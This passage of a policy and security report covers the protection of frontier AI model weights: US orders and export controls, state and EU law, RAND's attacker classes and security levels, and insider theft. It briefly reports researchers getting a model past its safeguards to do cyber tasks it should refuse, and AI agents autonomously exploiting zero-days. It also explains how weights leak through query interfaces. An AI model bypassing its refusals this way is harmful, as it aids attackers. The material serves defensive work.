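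The export rule also remained in the Code of Federal Regulations after Commerce announced in May that it planned to rescind the rule and would not enforce it. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the announcement was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress. According to the law firm Pillsbury, GAO concluded that the instruction not to enforce was such a rule, but that the planned rescission was not, because Commerce hadn't yet taken the steps to carry it out. Commerce sent a final rule to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, and withdrew it on March 13, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

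A company that sends closed weights abroad without a licence is relying on officials' promise not to enforce a written rule, and later officials could enforce it. A cautious company might follow the rule anyway.

### Executive Order 14409 and its unpublished framework

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed a new order on AI security, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Its aims include protecting American intellectual property "from exploitation and theft by adversaries", but it does not mention model weights, and most of its instructions concern attacks that people might carry out with AI. Agencies are to strengthen government networks, set up a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, and give hospitals, banks and utilities better defensive tools. The Attorney General is to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into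 computers.

Section 3 deals with the developers of the most capable models. It gave agencies 60 days, until August 1, to complete two tasks, one of which was to create a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and a threshold above which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would designate a model a "covered frontier model". The 2023 order had based its threshold on training compute, which developers can calculate for themselves in advance. Under the new order, they have to ask the government whether a model is covered.

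The second task was to design a voluntary framework with the developers. A participating company would give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and would help it choose them. The order rules out using this section to create mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

The framework's only express security conditions apply to the government's access. They call for confidentiality, cybersecurity, and protection against insiders and misuse of intellectual property. These conditions are sensible, because each additional organisation with access to an unreleased model gives attackers another target. The risk depends heavily on whether officials query the model on the developer's servers or receive a copy of the weights, and the order does not specify which. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems holding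 sensitive model details and data on cyber threats could attract attackers.

The government finished the framework in August but did not publish it, and Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that officials had no plans to do so. Companies reviewed a draft at the White House on August 4. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026) reported that outsiders did not know the thresholds, which models the framework covered, or who the trusted partners were. However, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, the framework would leave out open models.

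CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) confirmed that the framework was still unpublished on September 10. It was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked whether it allowed developers to share models with foreign governments. Keeping the test classified is defensible, since a detailed list of dangerous cyber tasks might help attackers and would let developers train for the test. Hiding who may take part and what participants must do is harder to justify, because a small developer cannot prepare for conditions it has never seen.

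### Export controls on Anthropic's models

On June 12, 2026, ten days after the administration signed an order that disclaimed licensing, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a government licence before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the requirement covered giving access to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

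The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) traces the letter to reports that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it perform cybersecurity tasks it should have refused. The worry was therefore that someone could misuse the model through an account. Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The company argued that other available models could already do what the researchers had shown, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. A White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

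Commerce withdrew the controls on June 30, citing a new evaluation of "diversion risks", Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day. In return, according to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Mythos 5 would go only to approved US organisations. These security commitments are more specific than what any public federal rule requires of developers, but Anthropic negotiated them privately with the government, and they apply to no other company.

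The legal basis is uncertain. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the use of export law unprecedented and questioned whether it lets the government decide who may use an AI system. Copying weights to a server abroad resembles a traditional export because the recipient gets the technology itself, whereas a chatbot customer receives only answers.

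Some critics think the episode made the voluntary framework compulsory in practice. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) cites OpenAI's decision, two weeks after the letter, to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had cleared a wider release. The center is an advocacy group opposed to Trump, and its article is by Conner, who made a similar argument in October, so the two are not independent assessments. Still, the sequence of events supports the claim that a large developer would hesitate to refuse a request. An analysis at the legal site Just Security argued that formal licensing would need a statute and that courts would quickly block an attempt without one.

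Any pressure on companies to cooperate mainly concerns when they release a model and to whom. A developer could give the government 30 days of access and still keep the model's weights on a poorly guarded server.

### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

Three days after the June order, Trump signed a memorandum on AI in defense and intelligence that comes closer to addressing theft. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the military, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA 120 days, until October 3, to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to help secure the most advanced American AI. It lists "malicious distillation attacks" as one of the threats, which the 2023 order did not. It doesn't mention model weights, though help against theft would fall within its terms.

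Agencies may share intelligence about attackers, help vet staff, run joint red-team exercises, improve the physical security of data centers and support research that industry can't do by itself. Companies can decline this help, some of which they would struggle to arrange alone. For example, a private company usually can't learn that a foreign service has approached one of its engineers, but an intelligence agency might. This help could do more for the security of model weights than another written report, provided that the agencies commit enough people to it.

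The memorandum told government agencies to write baseline AI security practices for their own defense and intelligence systems within the same 120 days. They must also make sure, through contracts or other means, that no supplier or adversary can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge. A developer who sells to the Pentagon may therefore have to show that nobody can secretly replace or alter the model. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) predicts that agencies will turn the memorandum's principles into contract terms, and notes that they must end contracts with companies that show a pattern of acting against the policy. The memorandum also rescinded Biden's National Security Memorandum 25, the October 2024 directive on AI, which had remained in force after the 2023 order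 was repealed.

### Duties under state law

California makes developers more publicly accountable for the security of model weights than the federal government does. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had over $500 million in revenue the previous year. Operations used in later fine-tuning count towards the total, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by dividing the work into stages.

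Each of these companies must write and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must include the company's cybersecurity practices for protecting unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". The company may leave out details that would weaken its security or reveal trade secrets.

California's law, like Biden's order, sets no minimum level of protection, so a company could comply by publishing an unambitious framework. But the company must carry out what it publishes, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if it doesn't. The drawback is that a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. Customers and journalists can at least compare the published frameworks, which they could not do with the confidential reports to Commerce.

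The duty to report incidents is narrow for theft. A developer must tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Unauthorised access to weights, or their exfiltration, counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and secretly used it for research, the developer would not have to report the theft under this provision.

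New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Lawmakers amended it to resemble California's law more closely, and it now largely takes the same approach, including a published framework that covers the security of unreleased weights. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) gives the same $500 million revenue threshold as California's law and a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

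Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) identifies it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. All the reporting rules rely on companies' own accounts, and audits address this weakness by having outsiders check them. The audits' value for weight security will depend on how closely auditors examine the machines and access records as well as the written policies.

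These laws may not last in their present form. In December 2025, Trump signed an order that directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they considered burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, but Congress could override them.

### The European Union's duty to protect models

The European Union requires developers to secure their most powerful models and to describe how they do it. Article 55 of its AI Act applies to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", and the act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is one of these. This threshold is a tenth of the American one, so it covers many more models. American companies must comply if they offer such a model in the EU.

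Under Article 55, the developer must "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. It must also test the model, reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The article does not mention weights or define an adequate level of protection. A recital, a non-binding introductory passage that guides interpretation, mentions model theft and gives securing the weights as one way to prevent it.

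The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives "adequate" a more definite meaning. A developer that signs must state which attackers its security should withstand, and these must include outside attackers who don't work for a state, and insiders. The code then lists protections for weights that the developer has not published:

- a register of every device and location that holds the weights
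- controls that stop people copying them to devices the company does not manage
- encryption in storage and in transit
- confidential computing, in which hardware keeps the weights isolated while the model is running
- restrictions on physical access to the machines

A signatory may use other methods if they achieve the same objectives. It must also send the AI Office a first report within five days of learning of a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, such as the exfiltration of its weights. A signatory would therefore have to report a theft to the AI Office even if it did not have to report it to California's emergency office. The security commitment does not apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download. A thief would gain little from stealing such a model.

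Companies must comply with Article 55, but signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, so it has to show by other means that its protection is adequate. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. Fines this large give companies a reason to take the duty seriously, although they have plenty of room to argue about what "adequate" means.

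| Measure | Who is covered | Report or protect | Weights named? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked January 2025) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; owners of large clusters | Report | Yes | Up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both |
| Export rule of January 2025 (not enforced) | Holders of closed weights above 10^26 operations | Neither; licence needed to send weights to most countries | Yes | Export-law penalties, if enforced |
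| Executive Order 14409 | Developers of covered frontier models who choose to take part | Neither; early access for the government | No | None |
| NSPM-11 | Defense and intelligence agencies; companies that choose to take part | Agencies must set security practices for their own systems | No | None, but suppliers can lose contracts |
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations with over $500 million in revenue | Report, and follow the published framework | Yes, if unreleased | Up to $1 million per violation |
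| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Report, and follow the published framework | Yes, if unreleased | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Protect, and report serious incidents | Not in the article; yes in the code of practice | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

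## Choosing which attackers to defend against

Signatories of the EU's code of practice must state which attackers their security should withstand. A security team has to decide this before it spends much money, because measures that stop a criminal with a stolen password may do little against an engineer who has taken a bribe. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND study by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), provides terms for describing these attackers. It sorts attack operations into five classes and matches each with a level of protection.

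The researchers interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior employees of frontier AI companies, six government security officials and six experts from the security industry. They also reviewed published attacks and listed ways to steal weights, which they call attack vectors. They kept a vector if they found a real attack that had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that remain secret. The experts then scored how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker, saw the draft scores and debated them in workshops. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors, and the published scores are the researchers' judgment of where opinion centered, so a one-point difference between two scores means little.

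### Five classes of attack operation

The classes describe operations rather than groups, since one spy agency may spend a few weeks on one target and years on another. Each row gives the rough upper limit for its class:

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Typical operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 | Lone professionals; criminal groups' low-priority attacks |
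| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Months | $1 million | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 specialists | A year | $10 million | Routine operations of leading state agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The few operations a leading state cares about most |

An OC4 operation has ten times the budget of an OC3 operation, but the larger difference is that a state can intercept communications and protect its hackers from prosecution. Nevo and colleagues estimate that each of the most capable countries can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, so a leading AI developer would be unwise to assume that none will target it.

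An insider, such as a disgruntled researcher, has far less money and hacking skill than a crime syndicate but already has access to the company's systems. RAND still puts both in OC3 because defending against either takes about the same investment. A developer that chooses to stop only OC1 and OC2 therefore has no planned defense against its own staff.

### Thirty-eight ways to reach the weights

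The study lists 38 attack vectors in nine categories. Most are familiar from attacks on other kinds of company, as the cases RAND collected show:

- **Running unauthorized code** (4 vectors). The attacker exploits a flaw in software. The breach of the password manager LastPass began with a media program on an employee's home computer, for which a fix had existed for more than two years.
- **Compromising credentials** (4). In 2022 an attacker got into Uber by deceiving an employee, and also talked their way past the second login check.
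- **Undermining the access control system** (4). The CIA and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a maker of encryption devices, and weakened its products.
- **Bypassing the security system** (3). Forgotten copies and wrong settings belong here. In 2017 a Heathrow Airport employee dropped an unencrypted USB stick in the street that held the airport's confidential security plans.
- **AI-specific attacks** (5). These include exploiting flaws in machine-learning software, distillation, and working out weights from a model's answers.
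- **Unusual access to data or networks** (3). Attackers may eavesdrop, pick up signals that leak from hardware, or reach machines with no outside connection. The security company ESET counted 17 malware frameworks that had used USB devices to cross such gaps.
- **Physical access** (7), from planting a small device to a military takeover.
- **Supply chain attacks** (3). Thieves reached the retailer Target's customer data through its heating and air-conditioning contractor.
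- **Human intelligence** (5), such as bribery, extortion and planting a spy among job applicants.

The list covers theft only. It leaves out poisoned training data, for example, so a developer worried about tampering needs to add to it.

### What the feasibility scores mean

Each vector has a score from 1 to 5 for each class. A score of 1 means that a single operation has up to a 20% chance of success, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80%. A few rows show the range:

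| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking staff (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Less secure copies of the weights | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and exploiting a single zero-day | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Access to zero-days at scale | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Bribery | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Planting a job candidate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

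A zero-day is a software flaw that the vendor and the wider security community do not yet know about, so no patch exists.

"Success" here means only that the attack brings the thief closer to the weights, even if several steps remain. Each score is for an attack on an average technology company with only the most basic level of security. If the vector is an attack on a particular defense, the company is assumed to have that defense too. The score also accounts for whether the attacker would be willing to take the risk. So the 5 for social engineering by a crime syndicate means that the syndicate would very probably trick someone at a weakly defended company into doing something that brings it closer to the weights, not that the company has an 80% chance of losing them.

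A low score is less reassuring when attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%.

Some vectors score 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher only for states. Nevo and colleagues count eight of these in their text, though nine rows of their table fit the description:

- planting job candidates
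- using leverage over the company as a whole
- evading physical access controls
- breaking into tamper-resistant hardware
- armed break-ins
- military takeover
- reading signals that leak from hardware
- hiding backdoors in algorithms or products
- working out a model's weights from its answers

Most of these vectors require capabilities that a gang can't easily buy. Backdoors in common products, for example, require influence over technical standards or the companies that make the products, and a planted employee may need years to gain useful access. A developer that wants to stop only criminals and insiders can leave these vectors for later, but one that wants to stop states has to address them.

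### What each security level adds

Each security level should stop the attacker class with the same number, from SL1 for OC1 to SL5 for OC5. RAND assigned each defense to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the corresponding attack vector, then adjusted the lists with the experts. Each level also includes all the defenses from the levels below it.

| Level | Main additions | Independent layers |
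|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Best-effort encryption of weights, access controls and logs, a second login check | – |
| SL2 | Weights kept only on servers, monitoring of every copy, hardware login keys, outside security reviews | – |
| SL3 | Central storage on dedicated machines, access only through a restricted interface, approval by several people, an insider-threat program | 2 |
| SL4 | Hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, integrity tests for staff, a team that looks for zero-days | 4 |
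| SL5 | A completely isolated network for weight storage, supervised access for everyone, formal verification of key hardware | 8 |

A developer needs more layers of defense against attackers who have more zero-days. An attacker with two might get past one or two defenses before running out. An attacker with 50 can also break the monitoring software meant to raise the alarm, so some of the added layers need to be in hardware.

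The definition of SL5, the highest security level, is worded more tentatively than that of SL3. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of its attackers.

### Why strength in one category does not offset a gap in another

Each category may offer a separate route to the weights, and attackers can choose which to try. Suppose a developer faces nine independent routes, eight with a 1% chance of success and one, a forgotten copy on a research server, with a 50% chance. An attacker who tries all nine succeeds with probability 1 − 0.99^8 × 0.5, or about 54%. Spending heavily to close the eight well-defended routes completely would lower this only to 50%, while reducing the risk from the forgotten copy to 1% would lower it to about 9%.

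Layers along the same route work differently, because the attacker has to get through all of them. Four layers that each let through 20% of attempts would together let through 0.16% if they fail independently. But if all four run on the same operating system, one flaw in it may let an attacker through every layer.

For this reason Nevo and colleagues advise completing one level before spending much on the next. A company with an excellent isolated vault but careless password rules is still open to the attackers SL2 should stop, so the vault does not put it halfway between SL1 and SL5.

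### Where the experts disagreed

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and argued about details of SL3. They disagreed more about defending against states. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, including OC5, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights and whether limits on outgoing data would work.

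If either extreme view is right, a developer's spending on SL5 prevents no additional thefts. The case for SL5 depends on the middle view, that a state can succeed against SL3 but would often fail against something stronger. The evidence against the optimists is fairly good, since intelligence agencies and large technology companies with heavy security spending have suffered severe breaches. The pessimists' view is harder to judge. Several national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public, and failed attempts are probably even less visible.

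In 2024, RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" because off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined, capable state. To reach SL5, developers would probably need help from the national security agencies, and some of the work might take five years. Nevo, the study's lead author, later wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states.

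### A worked example

RAND does not tell a developer which level to choose. In a 2026 follow-up, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues apply the same five classes to training methods and other know-how. They also leave the choice to the company, noting that it may reasonably choose different levels for different assets, such as the fourth for its weights and the second for its know-how.

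A hypothetical developer expects that in 24 months it will finish a model that would be of real help in serious cyberattacks. If anyone could already download an equally capable model, SL2 might be enough. Otherwise, the developer needs at least SL3, because crime syndicates could make money with the model. State agencies would want it too, both to use and to learn what their rivals can do, and a leading state could easily use one of its 100 or more OC4 operations a year to steal it. The developer therefore aims for SL4, although it would prefer SL5 if it could reach it in time.

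It then compares its systems with the lists for SL1 to SL4 and finds five gaps. Its engineers estimate how long each would take to close:

| Gap | Level | Time needed | Latest start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old checkpoints on a research server | SL2 | 2 months | Month 22 |
| 300 employees can read the weight files | SL3 | 6 months | Month 18 |
| No insider-threat program | SL3 | 12 months | Month 12 |
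| No confidential computing | SL4 | 18 months | Month 6 |
| No hardware limits on outgoing data | SL4 | 36 months | A year ago |

The latest start date is the deadline minus the time needed. The hardware limits can't be ready when the model is, so the developer should order them at once, before it has finished SL3. Nevo and colleagues allow this exception to their usual advice when a company must move up several security levels within a few years. The developer must decide what to do during the 12 months between finishing the model and installing the limits. It could delay the model, keep it on a few isolated machines, or accept that a state might steal it.

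The developer should also start on the old checkpoints in the first week, even though waiting until month 22 would still meet the deadline. Dealing with them takes only two months, and less secure copies score 5 for OC4. Cutting the access list comes next, because it also makes the insider-threat program smaller and cheaper to run.

### How AI-assisted hacking changes the choice

The scores date from 2024, and AI models have since become very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Nevo and colleagues marked seven attack vectors as likely to change very quickly, but not the two that involve zero-days.

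Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (April 2026) that the company's new model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. They put a program and its source code in an isolated environment, assigned each copy of the model a different file and asked it to find a flaw. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and turned up a 27-year-old bug and several dozen other findings. The 27-year-old bug only lets an attacker crash a machine, which wouldn't help anyone copy weights. But the model also wrote an attack that gave an outsider with no password full control of a machine running the file-sharing server of FreeBSD, a related system. Anthropic engineers without formal security training asked the model to find attacks of this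 kind overnight and had a working one by morning.

Anthropic at first gave that model only to selected partners. By October, anyone could buy access to a model with the necessary skill. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (2026) reported that the security company XBOW had used an OpenAI model to build an attack on the Chrome browser from three separate flaws in six days. Google has fixed all three. In 2024, RAND gave $500,000 as an illustrative price for a Chrome flaw that lets an attacker run code.

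OpenAI's results the next month are most relevant to the "zero-days at scale" row. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026), an unreleased OpenAI model reproduced 1,724 flaws in Linux and wrote 948 working exploits that give an ordinary user of a machine full control of it. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,280 per exploit. At that price, the 50 zero-days that RAND used as its example of a very dangerous attacker would cost $64,000. An OC3 operation has up to $1 million, yet the experts gave it only a 2 for access to zero-days at scale.

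This comparison overstates the change somewhat. Criminals do not have OpenAI's unreleased model. The $1,280 figure is an average from a bulk search for any flaw in Linux, while a thief needs flaws in the particular machines that protect the weights. The exploits also work only for someone who already has some access to the machine, and Nevo and colleagues had already given crime syndicates a 5 for widening their access once inside.

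There is also evidence from real attacks. *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported that suspected China-linked hackers had used AI agents to take full control of a university server. Amazon uncovered the campaign, and the agents found the flaw without human guidance, according to *Cairn AI Framework Used in Autonomous Zero-Day Exploitation* (Paganini, 2026). A university server is much easier to break into than a well-guarded store of model weights, and the hackers may have had state backing. But anyone can download Cairn, the open-source framework that directed the agents, and attackers have used it in other cases too, according to *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (Zorz, 2026).

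Known flaws have also become more dangerous. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* that attackers can learn from a patch where the bug was, and many machines remain exposed until their owners install it. Markovic (2026) reported in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* that Google and its security subsidiary Mandiant had found an attack framework that exploited already patched flaws with no human input. Defenders also have more to fix. Google counted 5,045 newly disclosed flaws in January 2026 and 10,740 in August.

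These changes make each security level harder to reach. RAND defines each level by the attackers it should stop, and those attackers by their people, time and money. If the same money buys better attacks, a company that has completed the 2024 list for SL3 may no longer stop OC3. Some defenses may also belong in lower levels. Zero-days at scale scored 1 for OC2, so RAND's rule did not require SL2 to address them. At OpenAI's average price, a lone professional with $10,000 could afford seven exploits. If that raised the score to 2, SL2 would have to include defenses against zero-days at scale.

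AI helps attackers much less with vectors outside software. A gang with an excellent hacking model still has no armed units, no legal protection and no influence over a chip maker. RAND's single scale, on which each class of attacker has all the abilities of the class below, therefore separates attackers less well than it used to. A small group might now match a state agency at finding software flaws but be no better than before at planting an employee.

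Defenders can use the same models. OpenAI's system, for example, writes a patch for each flaw it finds. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more than attackers in the long run but warn of a difficult transition. When they published, software maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws their model had found.

The developer in the example should keep SL4 as its target but start the software measures earlier. It should install patches as soon as they appear, use its own model to look for flaws in its systems, and build its layers on different software so that one Linux flaw can't compromise them all. Above all, it should remove programs and connections that the machines holding the weights don't need. RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd as saying that against a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability", meaning that any exposed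 software will turn out to have a bug. That assumption was sensible in 2024 and is safer now that finding the bug may cost a few thousand dollars.

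## Restricting who can reach the weights

The hypothetical developer that aimed for SL4 had to remove its old checkpoints before cutting the list of 300 employees who could read its weight files. The same order makes sense for other developers, because they can't protect copies they have forgotten, and shortening the access list for the main copy achieves little if many people can still read another copy.

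### Finding every copy

RAND names five environments in which a developer may need to protect a model: training, research, internal use, the public API, and the premises of customers who run the model themselves. An inventory has to cover every copy of the weights in all five, including backups, checkpoints, fine-tuned versions and quantised versions. For each copy, it should record the location, the people and programs that can read it, and the date when the developer can delete it.

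Software can do much of the searching for copies of the weights, because few other files are so large. It can also compute a hash, a short fingerprint of a file's contents, and look for the same hash elsewhere. But hashes match only when files are identical, so to find quantised or compressed copies, the developer also needs to look for large files that nobody can explain and check which programs have read the originals.

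Brass-Gershovich and colleagues link stray copies to breaches at Uber and the US Department of Veterans Affairs. An inventory of copies doesn't prevent anyone from making another, and it soon goes out of date unless the developer also monitors copying.

### Central storage and separate keys

The developer then deletes the copies it doesn't need and moves the rest to a few dedicated servers. RAND calls this centralization a prerequisite for many other controls.

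The drawback of a central store is that an intruder who gets in may find every model. Scattering the copies would be worse, because each location would need the same guards, logs and updates. The developer can't keep only one copy of a model with many customers, because it has to run on many machines.

The next step is to encrypt the files and keep the keys in a key management system, a separate service that releases a key only to approved users and programs and records each release. Someone who steals a disk or a backup then gets unreadable data. Keys need separate storage because people are careless with them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a finding that 5.5 of every 1,000 code changes saved on GitHub contained an unprotected password, key or similar secret.

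Encrypting stored weights doesn't protect them while the model is running. The machine has to decrypt the weights to use them, and anyone who controls the machine may then be able to read them. Encryption also doesn't stop an employee who has permission to use the key from decrypting the weights.

A developer can also divide a master key so that nobody holds all of it. In the simplest scheme, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each of five people receives one point on the line. Any two of them can draw the line and recover the key. One person learns nothing, because a line through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use whole-number arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime, which guarantees that a single point reveals nothing about the key. Using a parabola instead of a line would require three people. The scheme also protects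 against accidents, since the company can lose one person's share without losing its weights.

### Fewer people, and two for sensitive actions

An attacker could bribe, threaten or deceive anyone who can read the weights, or take over their computer. Suppose each person has a probability *p* of becoming a thief or a victim in a given year, and that these events are independent. With *n* people, the probability of at least one such case is

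1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If copying the weights requires a second person's approval, a thief needs two people. With *p* at 0.1%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the yearly risks are:

| People with access | At least one compromised | At least two compromised |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 26% | 3.7% |
| 30 | 3.0% | 0.04% |

The two measures work well together, but the 0.04% figure is less reliable than it looks. One phishing campaign can catch several colleagues at once, which would raise the figure. It could also be too high, because two compromised people help a thief only if both are working for that thief.

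Copying weights to a new machine, releasing a key, and adding someone to the access list should all require a second approval. Changing the approval rule should require one too, or an administrator could switch it off. The rule still fails if the second person approves requests without reading them, which is likely if they get dozens a day, so it works best when such requests are rare.

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed over whether access to the weights must be limited to the low tens of people. Giving fewer people access leaves fewer ways for the weights to be stolen. But engineers have to repair a failing service at night, and researchers have to experiment on the model, so a company that cut access without changing how people work would slow itself down. Staff might also make unofficial copies to avoid the delay, which would leave the weights less safe than before.

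### Interfaces that run the model without exposing its files

A researcher who wants to test or fine-tune a model can send a job to the protected machines and get back answers, scores or a reference number for the new version, without the weights leaving those machines. The company can then reserve direct access for the few engineers who maintain the storage, while hundreds of others keep doing their research. This makes it much more practical to keep the number of people with direct access in the low tens.

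How well an interface protects the weights depends on what it lets users do. If researchers can run any program alongside the weights, that program can copy the weights. At SL3, RAND calls for interface code that offers only simple forms of access and uses as little outside software as possible.

Even a limited interface can reveal too much. A typical layer of a neural network multiplies a list of input numbers by a table of weights. Suppose a researcher can choose the layer's input freely and see its exact output. An input of 1 in the first position and 0 everywhere else returns the first column of the table. Moving the 1 to the second position returns the second column, so a layer with 10,000 inputs gives up all its weights after 10,000 requests. (Some layers also add a fixed number to each output, which an input of all zeros reveals.)

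Researchers who study how models work internally have good reasons to want such outputs. The interface can round the numbers, return averages, or limit how many requests one person can make. Each restriction will spoil some experiments, and new kinds of experiments will have to wait until someone extends the interface. A company therefore needs engineers dedicated to keeping the interface useful, or researchers will press to get their old access back.

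### The theft at Google

The prosecution of Linwei Ding shows how an insider can get past a large company's controls. Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for its AI data centers. The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) alleged that he began uploading confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account on May 21, 2022, and had uploaded more than 1,000 by May 2023. He copied material into the Apple Notes program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

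Google had many of the usual defenses. It monitored certain data transfers, logged employees' network activity, required two-factor authentication, and limited these files to staff whose work related to them, which included Ding. Within a month of his first upload, a Chinese start-up offered him the job of chief technology officer. By May 2023 he had founded his own company in China. He didn't tell Google about the offer or the company.

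Google caught Ding in December 2023, after he uploaded more files while in China. On December 8 he told an investigator that he had uploaded them to keep a record of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He resigned on December 26. Three days later Google learned that he had pitched his company to investors in Beijing. It cut off his access, searched his network history and found the earlier uploads, 19 months after they had begun. Camera footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office on days when he was in China. The FBI searched his home on January 6, 2024, the day before he was booked on a one-way flight to Beijing.

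Google's records contained evidence of the first uploads, so a full search on December 8 would probably have exposed them. The three-week delay mattered because Ding had not yet downloaded the stolen material to his own computer. He did that less than two weeks before he resigned, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, and so after signing the statement.

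He took no model weights. The files ran to more than 2,000 pages and described Google's AI chips, the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer, and a custom network card. He copied them by pasting their contents into a note-taking program, which would not have worked for two terabytes of weights.

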